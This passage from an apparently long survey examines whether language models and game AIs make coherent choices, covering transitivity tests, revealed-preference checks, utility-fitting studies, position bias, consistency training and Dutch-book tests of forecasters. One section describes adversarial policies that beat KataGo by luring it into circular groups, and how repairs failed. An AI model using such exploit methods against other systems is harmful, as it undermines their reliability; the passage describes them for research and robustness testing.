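With only 20 answers per pair, a test can also miss real violations. Toyoda points out that failing to reject transitivity is not evidence that it holds, and proposes a test that assumes intransitivity unless the data rule it out. If a model picks the higher-ranked of any two options 60% of the time, this test needs roughly 105 answers per pair to confirm weak stochastic transitivity at the usual 5% level. With 20 answers per pair, the model would have to pick the higher-ranked option about 15 times for every pair. Song and colleagues' statistics can also count in favour of transitivity, but 20 answers per pair are too few for them as well when a model's preferences are weak.

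### Predicting the next choice

The explanations differ in how much an observer who knows P(A, B) and P(B, C) can infer about how often the agent will pick A over C.

| Assumption | If both are 67% | If both are 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| One ranking with errors | 50–100% | 50–100% |
| Mixture of rankings | 33–100% | 80–100% |
| Bradley–Terry | 80% | 98.8% |

The Bradley–Terry model makes the most precise prediction, so it is the easiest to refute. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether a mixture predicts better. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items on each of four tasks: which city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and which person a runaway car should hit. They hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the hidden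 answers from the rest.

A mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry rankings, with some random guessing added, predicted the hidden answers at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. The mixture improved predictions most on the isotope and runaway-car tasks. Some models needed only one ranking for a task, while others needed the equivalent of almost five. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to have conflicting beliefs about Denver, the 19th-largest city in the United States. Denver was third among the 50 cities in two of the model's rankings, which had a combined weight of 41%, but 41st in its main ranking.

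Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain the inconsistencies they found, even when they hold the wording and order of the question fixed. Their statistical test supports a narrower claim, because it measures violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which requires P(A, C) to be at least as high as both P(A, B) and P(B, C). The Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition. The colleague who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time violates it, even though one ranking with uneven errors can explain his choices. Some models did show majority cycles, which are harder to explain this way. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

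This result is compatible with Wasson and colleagues' finding that few sets fit a mixture exactly, because an inexact model can still predict better than a simpler one. It also doesn't establish what the separate rankings represent. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over four wordings and both orders, so some of the rankings may reflect how the question was asked. They add that errors correlated across items could look the same as several rankings.

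We can predict much more if we find out what selects the ranking, just as we can predict the adviser's choices once we know what day it is. For a language model, the ranking might depend on the order of the options, the wording of the question, a role that the prompt assigns, or something that varies between conversations without our knowing it. We could test for this last possibility by asking all three questions in one conversation. If an agent draws one of the adviser's rankings at the start, and picks A over B and then B over C, it must be using the ranking A, B, C. It is then certain to pick A over C, although it does so in only a third of conversations overall. If it instead draws a new ranking for every question, or has cyclic preferences with independent errors, the probability stays at one third whatever its earlier answers were.

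Such a test would be hard to interpret if the model could see its earlier answers, because it might adjust later ones to match. Song and colleagues avoided this by asking every question separately, so their data can't show whether a model keeps to one ranking within a conversation.

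## How far language models' choices depart from a single ranking

Economists use purchases to test whether someone's choices fit a single ranking, a method called revealed preference. A purchase provides more information than a choice between two options, because the buyer chose it over many other things they could have afforded. Researchers have tried this method on language models, and have also asked models to choose between pairs drawn from hundreds of possible events. Some conclude that large models have coherent values, while others think this claim is too strong.

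### Testing consistency with purchases

Suppose an agent has $10 a day to spend on apples and pears, and always prefers more fruit to less.

| Day | Prices | What it buys | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Apples $1, pears $2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | $10 | $8 |
| Tuesday | Apples $2, pears $1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | $10 | $8 |

On Monday the model could have bought Tuesday's basket and had $2 left for more fruit, so it must prefer Monday's basket. On Tuesday it could have bought Monday's basket and had $2 left, so it must also prefer Tuesday's basket, which means no single ranking fits both purchases.

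An agent reveals a preference for basket X over basket Y if it buys X when Y costs no more. We can link these preferences into chains, so that X over Y and Y over Z give X over Z. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if an agent reveals a preference for X over Y, directly or through a chain, it never buys Y when X costs strictly less.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this condition is exactly what utility maximisation requires. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states the theorem in its modern form. A finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a continuous, concave utility function, increasing in the amounts of the goods, that every purchase maximises within its budget. This is also equivalent to being able to find a utility level u and a positive number λ (roughly, the value of an extra dollar) for each purchase,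 such that for any two purchases s and t

u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t × (cost of s at t's prices − cost of t at t's prices)

For the fruit, the two inequalities are

u_Tue − u_Mon ≤ −2λ_Mon and u_Mon − u_Tue ≤ −2λ_Tue

Adding the inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ_Mon + λ_Tue), which is impossible if both λs are positive. If the agent had bought 4 apples and 3 pears on Monday, and 3 apples and 4 pears on Tuesday, each basket would have cost $11 at the other day's prices. The inequalities would then hold with both utility levels set to 0 and both λs set to 1. Each purchase would maximise the same utility function within that day's budget: the smaller of a + 2p and 2a + p, where a is the number of apples and p is the number of pears.

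The triviality problem doesn't arise here because we fixed in advance what the agent cares about. It wants fruit, and it can't count "pears on a Monday" as a different good from pears on any other day.

### Measuring the size of a violation

GARP is a pass-or-fail test. Afriat also proposed a measure of how badly choices fail it, the critical cost efficiency index. To calculate it, we count an alternative as affordable only if it costs at most a fraction e of what the agent spent. As we lower e from 1, we ignore more comparisons, and the index is the value of e at which the violations disappear. In the fruit example, the other basket always costs 80% of what the agent spent, so the index is 0.8. Andrews notes that the economist Federico Echenique has criticised the common interpretations of the index, so a value of 0.8 may not mean that the agent wasted up to a fifth of its money.

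The index can also miss a violation. Suppose an agent buys 5 apples and 5 pears when both cost $1 each, and 6 apples and 4 pears when apples cost $2 and pears still cost $1. Both baskets cost $10 at the first prices, but at the second prices the first basket costs $15 and the second costs $16, so the agent violates GARP. If we lower e even slightly, the second basket no longer counts as affordable at the first prices, so the index is 1, the same as for an agent with no violations. Andrews proves that the probability of missing a violation this way is zero if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range and the agent always spends its whole budget.

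Another measure is how much money a trader could make from the agent. A trader who can buy at both days' prices could buy each fruit basket for $8 and sell it to the agent for $10, making $4 on sales of $20. This measure is positive whenever GARP fails, but it can jump when the agent's purchases change only slightly.

We can also count how many choices we would have to delete to make the rest consistent, which economists call the Houtman–Maks index. In the fruit example, we would delete one of the two choices. This count depends on how widespread the conflicts are, whereas the efficiency index depends on their size. An agent that makes 50 purchases might have an efficiency index of 0.6 because one purchase conflicts badly with the others, while another has an index of 0.98 but needs 20 deletions because it has small conflicts throughout its purchases. For a mostly consistent policy, the deletion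 count is often more useful, because subtracting it from the total gives the number of observed choices that a single utility function can explain.

### When a pass means little

A test is informative only if an inconsistent agent would probably fail it. Suppose an agent spends its $10 at random on both Monday and Tuesday, with every way of dividing the money equally likely. It violates GARP only if it buys fewer than 3⅓ apples on Monday, when they are cheap, and fewer than 3⅓ pears on Tuesday. Each of these purchases has a probability of one third, so the agent passes eight times out of nine. If it shops ten times at each set of prices, it fails 97% of the time.

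The number of goods matters as well. In the following example, an agent has $2 to spend on one piece of fruit:

| Apple | Banana | Cherry | What it buys | What it could have bought for $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1 | $3 | Apple | Banana |
| $3 | $2 | $1 | Banana | Cherry |
| $1 | $3 | $2 | Cherry | Apple |

The model's purchases reveal a preference for the apple over the banana, the banana over the cherry, and the cherry over the apple. No two of these purchases conflict, because the third fruit is too expensive each time, so we only find the cycle by looking at all three purchases.

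Economists have known since the 1950s that, with two goods, any longer cycle of purchases contains a direct reversal like the one between Monday and Tuesday. A test with two goods therefore can't find an agent that avoids direct reversals but still has cyclic preferences.

In the best-known early test of a language model, in 2023, Chen, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four areas: risk, time, sharing with others and food. Andrews reports that the average efficiency index was above 0.997 in every area, higher than for people in similar experiments. But the tasks had only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, which limits what we can learn from these scores. A simple habit can also produce a perfect score. An agent that always spends half its money on each good maximises the product of the two amounts, so it satisfies GARP at any prices. An agent that always spends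 everything on the same good also satisfies GARP. The result shows that GPT-3.5 responded to prices in a regular way, but not that it had any particular interest in the goods.

### Utilities fitted to 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested a much wider range of choices. They collected 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 language models which of two events they preferred, allowing only the answers "A" or "B". They showed pairs in both orders and pooled the answers.

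They fitted a Thurstonian model to the choices. It resembles the Bradley–Terry model, but the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next according to a normal distribution, with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x, y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's mean is one combined standard deviation above y's, the model picks x 84% of the time.

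The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger models, and the probability of a cycle among three sampled outcomes fell below 1% for the largest. Larger models also valued a lottery closer to the expected utility of its prizes. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed similar when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages or changed the wording, punctuation or labels. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

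An agent that chose at random would produce cycles in 25% of triples, so these models are clearly not choosing at random. But when the outcomes are so varied, a model can have a cycle rate below 1% and still choose at random between many pairs. Suppose a model ranks all 500 outcomes and always follows its ranking when two outcomes are more than 42 places apart, but flips a coin when they are closer, which happens for 16% of pairs. A triple can form a cycle only if its middle outcome is within 42 places of both the others, and on average a quarter of such triples do. About 1% of random triples are therefore cycles. A low cycle rate is good evidence that a model distinguishes outcomes as different as asteroids and kayaks, but weak evidence about how it chooses between a kayak and a horse.

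### Making an option better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) looked at smaller differences. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They used this check, the sweetening test for preferential gaps, to look for inconsistency.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three worse and three better versions of each of 146 statements from Mazeika and colleagues' collection, which gave a seven-step ladder for each statement. A ladder might run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. GPT-5.5 checked whether each step was a real improvement, and 100 ladders remained. Each model tested then compared every step with 30 other statements, ten times in each order. Each pairing of a ladder with a comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates, so there are 3,000 curves per model. A curve passes if the win rate never falls as the option improves.

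| Model | Curves that pass, without reasoning | Curves that pass, with reasoning | Curves with a clear trend, without reasoning | Curves with a clear trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
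| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

When GPT-5.4 compared two steps of the same ladder directly, without reasoning, it picked the better one 99% of the time, so disagreement about which version is better can't explain the failures. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than GPT-5.4, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B passed on 60% of curves. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier claims about coherent values were too strong.

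The pass rate is a strict measure, because a single dip in six steps fails the whole curve. If dips were independent and equally likely at every step, a pass rate of 41.3% would mean a dip at about one step in seven, and 58.6% would mean about one in twelve. A curve can also dip without a preference cycle. If a model picks a generator over a book 95% of the time, and a better generator over the same book 90% of the time, it fails the test but still prefers both generators to the book.

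Some dips may also be sampling noise. Ajayi and colleagues expect a coherent model to pass on nearly 100% of curves, but this is only true if there is little randomness in its answers. If the true win rate is 50% at two neighbouring steps and the 20 answers at each step are independent, the better option will score lower 44% of the time. Even if the true rate rises from 45% to 55%, it will score lower about 21% of the time. An agent with a preferential gap that picks at random throughout would pass on only 0.2% of curves. The noise in this experiment was probably smaller, since Ajayi and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero and report that most win rates were close to 0 or 1. This makes the dips harder to dismiss as noise.

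The test is also too lenient because flat curves pass. Some flat curves may be reasonable, since someone can prefer a cure for a disease to even the best generator. But a model that always picks the first option also passes, because it produces a win rate of exactly 50% at every step. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate with reasoning, but the smallest share of curves with a statistically clear trend. Reasoning raised the pass rate for five of the six models in the table, but lowered the share of curves with a clear trend for all six. Some of the improvement may therefore come from flatter curves rather than better tracking of quality.

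Ajayi and colleagues also checked whether a model's choices depended on the option's quality at all. They hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. Their predictions correctly ranked 92% of pairs in which one answer chose the ladder statement and the other did not, compared with 66% when the researchers shuffled the steps. So the models generally respond to quality, but not reliably at every step.

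Pass rates were lowest for statements about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest this is because models reproduce disagreements in their training data. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because only one ladder covered religion and only three covered personal freedom.

### Identical options with different labels

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose from pairs of investment portfolios whose only relevant features were expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). The models had to answer with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster read the probability of each answer directly from the open-weight models and estimated it for most of the others by asking repeatedly.

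All 12 models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk to one that was worse on both. Transitivity was also high. In triples where a model preferred A to B and B to C, eleven models also preferred A to C at least 95% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 86% of the time. Random answers would score 50% on this measure rather than the usual 75%, because it includes only triples whose first two choices fit this pattern.

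The models did much worse when Buchanan and Foster changed things that shouldn't matter. They offered the same portfolio twice, as A and as B, and scored each model from 0, if it always picked one letter, to 1, if it picked each half the time. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1. They also added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two in every respect. This should leave the odds between the original two unchanged, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives (not the same as the independence axiom for lotteries). Scores on this test ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B down to 0.12 for Gemma 4. In a single comparison, a score of 0.92 means the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, and a score of 0.12 means a factor of about 15.

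Buchanan and Foster say that a bias between identical portfolios has no economic consequences, since the investor gets the same thing either way. But they also measured how often seven open-weight models picked the same position after the two portfolios swapped places:

| Pair of portfolios | Choices determined by position |
|---|---|
| One is better on both return and risk | 0% |
| One has a higher return but more risk | 14% |
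| Equally good according to the fitted utilities | 42% |

In the middle row, the portfolios differ, and an investor might care which one she gets. If she delegates many such decisions, about one in seven will depend on the order in which the options are listed.

Reasoning before an answer can strengthen an irrelevant influence such as an option's position. When Buchanan and Foster told four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the estimated position bias grew in all four and reversed direction in one. The models also became more sensitive to expected return, but in Llama 3.1 8B position bias grew faster. Being in the favoured position was worth roughly 4.5 percentage points of expected return without reasoning and 14 points with it. These models are much weaker than those Ajayi and colleagues tested with reasoning, so the results don't directly conflict.

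### Why the studies disagree

A measure of consistency can reward random answers or position bias, depending on its definition.

| Measure | Score if choices are random | Score if the model always picks the first option | Reported scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles among three outcomes (Mazeika and colleagues) | 25% | 25% | Below 1% for the largest models |
| Curves without a dip (Ajayi and colleagues) | 0.2% | 100% | 10% to 80% |
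| Transitive triples (Buchanan and Foster) | 50% | No score | 86% to 100% |
| Equal treatment of identical portfolios (Buchanan and Foster) | 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.84 |

The three studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Mazeika and colleagues mostly compared outcomes that were far apart, where even a crude ranking avoids cycles. Ajayi and colleagues made small changes to one option and counted any decline as a failure. Buchanan and Foster varied how far apart the options were and found that their order had no effect on easy choices but determined many close ones. All three results are consistent with large models following a fairly stable ranking when options differ a lot, with order and wording having more influence when options are close.

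Pooling answers hides part of this influence, as it did in Wasson and colleagues' averages. Mazeika and colleagues combined answers from both option orders before fitting utilities, and Buchanan and Foster removed the position effect before testing transitivity. Their high scores therefore don't describe the choices a user sees when the options are presented only once.

The disagreement about scale may also come from differences in how far apart the options are. A larger model that is better at telling good outcomes from bad ones will produce fewer cycles among very different outcomes, but it may still handle neighbouring steps of a ladder badly. Ajayi and colleagues compared only a few models from each developer, and developers often train small models on larger models' outputs, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size itself.

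A fitted ranking is reasonably good for predicting whether a model will choose to prevent a famine or to win a kayak, but poor for predicting which of two similar job applicants the model will pick, unless we also know how the prompt lists them.

### Training models to be consistent

Developers might use the same tests to make models more consistent. Andrews proposes generating artificial choice problems, collecting a model's answers, and penalising it in training for violations. Nobody has to label the right answers, because the penalty depends only on how consistent the model's answers are with one another. For purchases, the penalty could be 1 minus the efficiency index, which would be 0.2 for the fruit buyer. Andrews prefers this index to the trader's profit partly because it changes smoothly with the agent's choices.

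A similar penalty works for probabilities. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance to rain and a 50% chance to no rain. Someone could charge the model 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. The model would pay $1.10 and get back $1 whatever the weather. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities allows a guaranteed loss like this exactly when no probability measure fits it, so the size of the loss can serve as a penalty.

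Andrews favours tests based on representation theorems because they are complete. If a model's purchases satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), no further test of the same purchases can show that it isn't maximising a utility function. But Andrews doesn't train a model, and stresses that the theorems place no limits on which utility function a model ends up with.

We can see the problem by correcting the fruit buyer:

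| Correction | Monday | Tuesday | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 apples, 4 pears | 4 apples, 2 pears | 0.2 |
| Change Tuesday's purchase | 2 apples, 4 pears | 2 apples, 6 pears | 0 |
| Change Monday's purchase | 6 apples, 2 pears | 4 apples, 2 pears | 0 |

One corrected agent favours pears and the other favours apples. Both get the same penalty, so which one we get depends on the rest of the training process. If the goods were a user's privacy and an advertiser's revenue, the choice between corrections would matter a lot. Training for consistency can therefore change an agent's values, at least where its earlier choices conflicted, but it gives no reason to expect the change to be an improvement.

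Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards a utility function with a level of risk aversion they chose. One version of the training only rewarded choices that matched this utility function. Another also penalised the model when position, an irrelevant third portfolio, or other features that shouldn't matter influenced its choices.

| Training | Target risk aversion | Measured risk aversion | Identical portfolios | Irrelevant third portfolio |
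|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.0091 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Target only | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Target and consistency | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Target only | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Target and consistency | 0.0045 | 0.0046 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The consistency penalties made the model much less sensitive to an irrelevant option while leaving its measured risk aversion almost unchanged. This suggests that developers can adjust a model's values and the regularity of its choices separately, at least for two-number portfolios. The two versions also differed in other training settings, so the penalties may not explain all of the difference. At the higher target, one kind of consistency got slightly worse, with the share of transitive triples falling from 99.9% to 95.8%. Buchanan and Foster tested the models on new portfolios, but not on other decisions involving risk,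 such as whether to buy insurance.

Mazeika and colleagues also trained for particular values. They had a language model play citizens with profiles drawn from United States census data, collected six votes on each of 12,746 questions, and fine-tuned a model to match the votes. They report that this reduced political bias and carried over to new scenarios. The target may be inconsistent, because different citizens voted on different questions and majority votes can form cycles, and a model that matched the votes perfectly would copy any cycles in them.

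Even if training reduced the penalty to zero, that would show consistency only among the choices used to calculate it. Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, such as a grocery shopper or an investor, and testing consistency within that role, because it isn't clear that answers in different roles should agree. A model trained this way could satisfy GARP in every role while valuing the same goods differently in each.

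## Learned policies that are inconsistent in places

A policy is locally incoherent if its choices in some situations conflict with the goals or values that describe its choices elsewhere. Suppose a warehouse robot carries thousands of parcels to the right loading bays, but whenever it passes the charging station with a red parcel, it puts the parcel back on the shelf. An observer who assumes the robot is trying to deliver parcels will predict nearly everything it does but be wrong every time in this situation.

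### Other explanations for the same behaviour

The robot's behaviour could also come from noise, ignorance, or a goal that depends on the context. We can often tell these apart by repeating the situation with one thing changed.

| Explanation | What the robot does when we repeat the situation | What would make it deliver the red parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Sometimes returns the parcel, sometimes delivers it | Making its choices less random |
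| Ignorance | Returns it every time | Correcting a list that wrongly marks red parcels as cancelled |
| Goal that depends on context | Returns it every time, and finds another route if we block the first | Removing the instruction to restock red parcels |
| Local incoherence | Returns it every time, but gets stuck if we block the route | More training in that situation |

A robot that acts on a wrong list is coherent, because its choices fit its goal and its information. A robot that follows an instruction to restock red parcels is also coherent. But because of the triviality problem, we should attribute this longer goal to it only if doing so helps us predict something new, such as the detour.

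Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. With no deadline, its choice stayed the same when they swapped the order of the options. They then set deadlines of one to five years, so that only the $20,000 could arrive in time. The model picked the larger sum about half the time, because of position bias rather than noise. The prompt stated the deadline and both delays, so the model had the information it needed. Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI chose the $20,000 in 95% to 100% of cases.

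### How training leaves gaps

Training adjusts a policy to reduce its average loss over the situations it meets. Suppose one situation makes up 1 in 10,000 of these, and the policy's loss there is 1. That situation adds only 0.0001 to the average. An adjustment that takes 0.0002 off the average by improving choices in other situations still lowers the average overall, even if it doubles the loss in the rare one.

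The policy also affects which situations come up in training. A game program that learns by playing against itself faces an opponent with the same misjudgements. If the program rates a weak position as safe, its opponent does too and has no reason to attack it, so training may never reveal the weakness.

A network can also learn separate rules for separate contexts, and the rules may disagree where the contexts meet. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' test, the smaller Claude models got their high scores from a simple two-way rule that broke down at longer deadlines. A model following a rule like "if there is a deadline, take the earlier payment" would choose correctly with a three-year deadline, but with a 20-year deadline it would turn down a larger payment that would arrive in time.

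### A loop with three rooms

Small errors of this kind can add up to a large loss if they form a loop. Suppose an agent is in one of three rooms, A, B and C. In each room it can leave and collect $5, or pay $1 to move to the next room, and room C leads back to A. After training, the agent rates leaving at 5 and moving on at 6 in every room. It always takes the option with the higher rating, so it keeps circling, paying $3 a lap, and never collects the $5.

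We can find the error by comparing neighbouring rooms. The Bellman equation requires an action's rating to equal its immediate payoff plus the rating of the best action in the situation it leads to. Here that means

rating of moving on = −1 + the higher of the next room's two ratings

The next room's higher rating is 6, so moving on should be rated 5. The agent rates it 6, an error of 1 in every room. The correct rating is even lower than 5, because the 6 in the next room is also wrong. If we apply the equation repeatedly, the rating for moving on settles at 4 in every room, and the agent then leaves at once.

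The damage depends on how the errors are arranged as well as on their size:

| Ratings of moving on in A, B and C | Errors in A, B and C | What the agent does, starting in C |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 0, 0, 0 | Leaves with $5 |
| 4.9, 4.9, 4.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | Leaves with $5 |
| 4, 4, 6 | 0, −1, 2 | Moves to A and leaves, $4 in total |
| 6, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 1 | Circles for ever |
| 6, 7, 8 | 0, 0, 3 | Circles for ever |

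Errors of 0.9 do no harm because leaving still has the highest rating, while errors of 1 keep the agent circling. If an agent goes round a loop like this, its errors must add up to the penalty for one lap, but they can all be in one place. In the last row, rooms A and B satisfy the equation, so an observer who checks only those two rooms finds nothing wrong. In the third row, room B shows an error although its rating is correct, because it conflicts with the wrong rating in C, so the equation can't be used to tell which of two conflicting ratings is wrong.

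An agent that kept learning by replacing each rating with the value from the equation after every move would escape within five moves. A network whose weights stay fixed after release never makes these corrections.

Wentworth (2024), in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, compares an agent's ratings to a cache, a store of results that a program has already worked out. His first example stores the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the previous two. If the entry after 3 and 5 is 11, we know that something is wrong without looking at the rest, because 3 + 5 = 8. If the program then calculates further entries from the 11, they will all be wrong, even though only the 11 breaks the rule. The next two, for example, will be 16 and 27 instead of 13 and 21.

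Wentworth shows that if an agent cares only about the final outcome, the equations linking its earlier ratings are the same whatever outcome it wants. We can therefore test whether it is pursuing some final outcome without knowing which one. The test doesn't work if the agent may also care about what happens along the way. An agent that enjoyed each move as much as it disliked paying $1 would satisfy the equations with ratings of 6 in every room. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a follow-up, adds that the proof doesn't hold if the agent is unsure what situation it is in, as agents outside games usually are.

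### Go programs and circular groups

In the board game Go, players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query that copy's network while planning. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large circular group and then capture that group.

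The Go program KataGo lost every game it played without search against an opponent trained to exploit it. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97% of games. With ten million positions per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The opponent plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the opponent's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

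Go involves no chance or hidden information, so a position should have the same rating before and after both players make their best moves. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo rated its chance of winning above 99%, but the rating then collapsed, often one move before the capture. As in the three rooms, its ratings of successive situations conflicted.

KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from circular positions, and the original attack soon stopped working. Wang and colleagues then trained their attacking program further, and it won 47% of games against the repaired KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested two other repairs along with later versions of this one. The last column gives results against programs that examined 65,536 positions per move.

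| Repair | Original attack | New circular attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on circular positions, up to May 2024 | Rarely worked | Won 56% |
| Nine rounds of finding an attack and training against it | Rarely worked | Won 42% |
| New program with a different type of network | Won 2.5%, with less search | Won 78% |

After training on circular positions, KataGo was also vulnerable to a different attack, which got it to give away two stones for no reason. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version searching 512 positions per move.

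Each repair taught the program to handle the circular positions it had seen, but not circular groups in general. To humans, the new attacks look much like the old ones and are no harder to stop. KataGo's developer had suggested that KataGo's type of network evaluates groups by a local rule that fails on large circles. Since a different type of network had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues think learning from self-play is a more likely cause. The repairs made attacks require more computation. One new attack on the nine-round program won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

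### Checking chess engines against themselves

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for similar conflicts without training an opponent. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine that rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating a board without pawns shouldn't change the rating. Playing the only legal move shouldn't change it either, and playing the engine's recommended move should change it very little. The last two checks are versions of the Bellman equation.

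| Check | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Fluri and colleagues ran the engine in a deterministic mode, so these differences aren't noise. Some of the errors would lose games. In one position from a master-level game, the engine put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move, then put it at 0% after Black made that move.

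Examining eight times as many positions per move made failures 3 to 6.6 times rarer. But the failure rate also depends heavily on how the test positions are chosen. An algorithm that searched for bad cases found rating differences above 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of the boards it tried, compared with 0.05% of random boards.

### Forecasts that a bettor can exploit

Language models that forecast events have much higher failure rates. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models logically related questions separately and calculated how much a bettor could be sure of winning. The bettor trades with a market maker whose opening prices are the model's probabilities. If the model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the guaranteed profit is

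−2 log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) )

This is zero if p + q = 1. It is about 0.01 if the model gives 50% and 60%, and Paleka and colleagues counted any value of 0.01 or more as a failure. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of the tests that paired a question with its opposite, 56% of those that worded one question in two ways, and 27% of those in which one event implied another.

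More consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately, but making a model more consistent didn't reliably make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues replaced a model's answers with the nearest ones that a bettor couldn't exploit on a particular test, the model did better on that test but not reliably on others. Earlier, Fluri and colleagues had prompted GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question. Serious conflicts between its answers to opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between its answers to different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), rewarding a small model for accurate forecasts during training reduced its exploitable inconsistency by 15% overall but increased it by 46% for opposite questions.

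Newer models still make these errors. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an 80% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026, and a higher chance that it would close below $140. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed share and asked it 14 questions about the next day, each in a new session.

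In one case, a model gave probabilities of 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges of returns, but 81.67% to the combined range. A bettor can buy a third of a unit on each smaller range and sell a third of a unit on the combined range. The payouts cancel whatever happens, and she keeps (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011 per unit staked. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

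Noise explains little of this inconsistency for GPT-OSS-120B, because 95% of its answers were the same across five repetitions. Irrelevant remarks mattered more, since adding a note from the user such as "my gut says the probability is around 70%" could increase the profit tenfold. But when Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions in one prompt, the profit almost disappeared. This may help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found most models highly consistent, since its checks compared possible outcomes of the same event, which a model can consider together.

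Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, used the same idea to repair forecasts that GPT-5.1 made with web search. They generated related questions, collected a forecast and its reasoning for each one, and trained a smaller model to revise all the forecasts together. Measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%, and the average squared error of the forecasts fell by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the error fell by only 2.7%. The reasoning probably helps because the probabilities alone don't show which of two conflicting forecasts to change.

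### Whether next-word predictors must be incoherent

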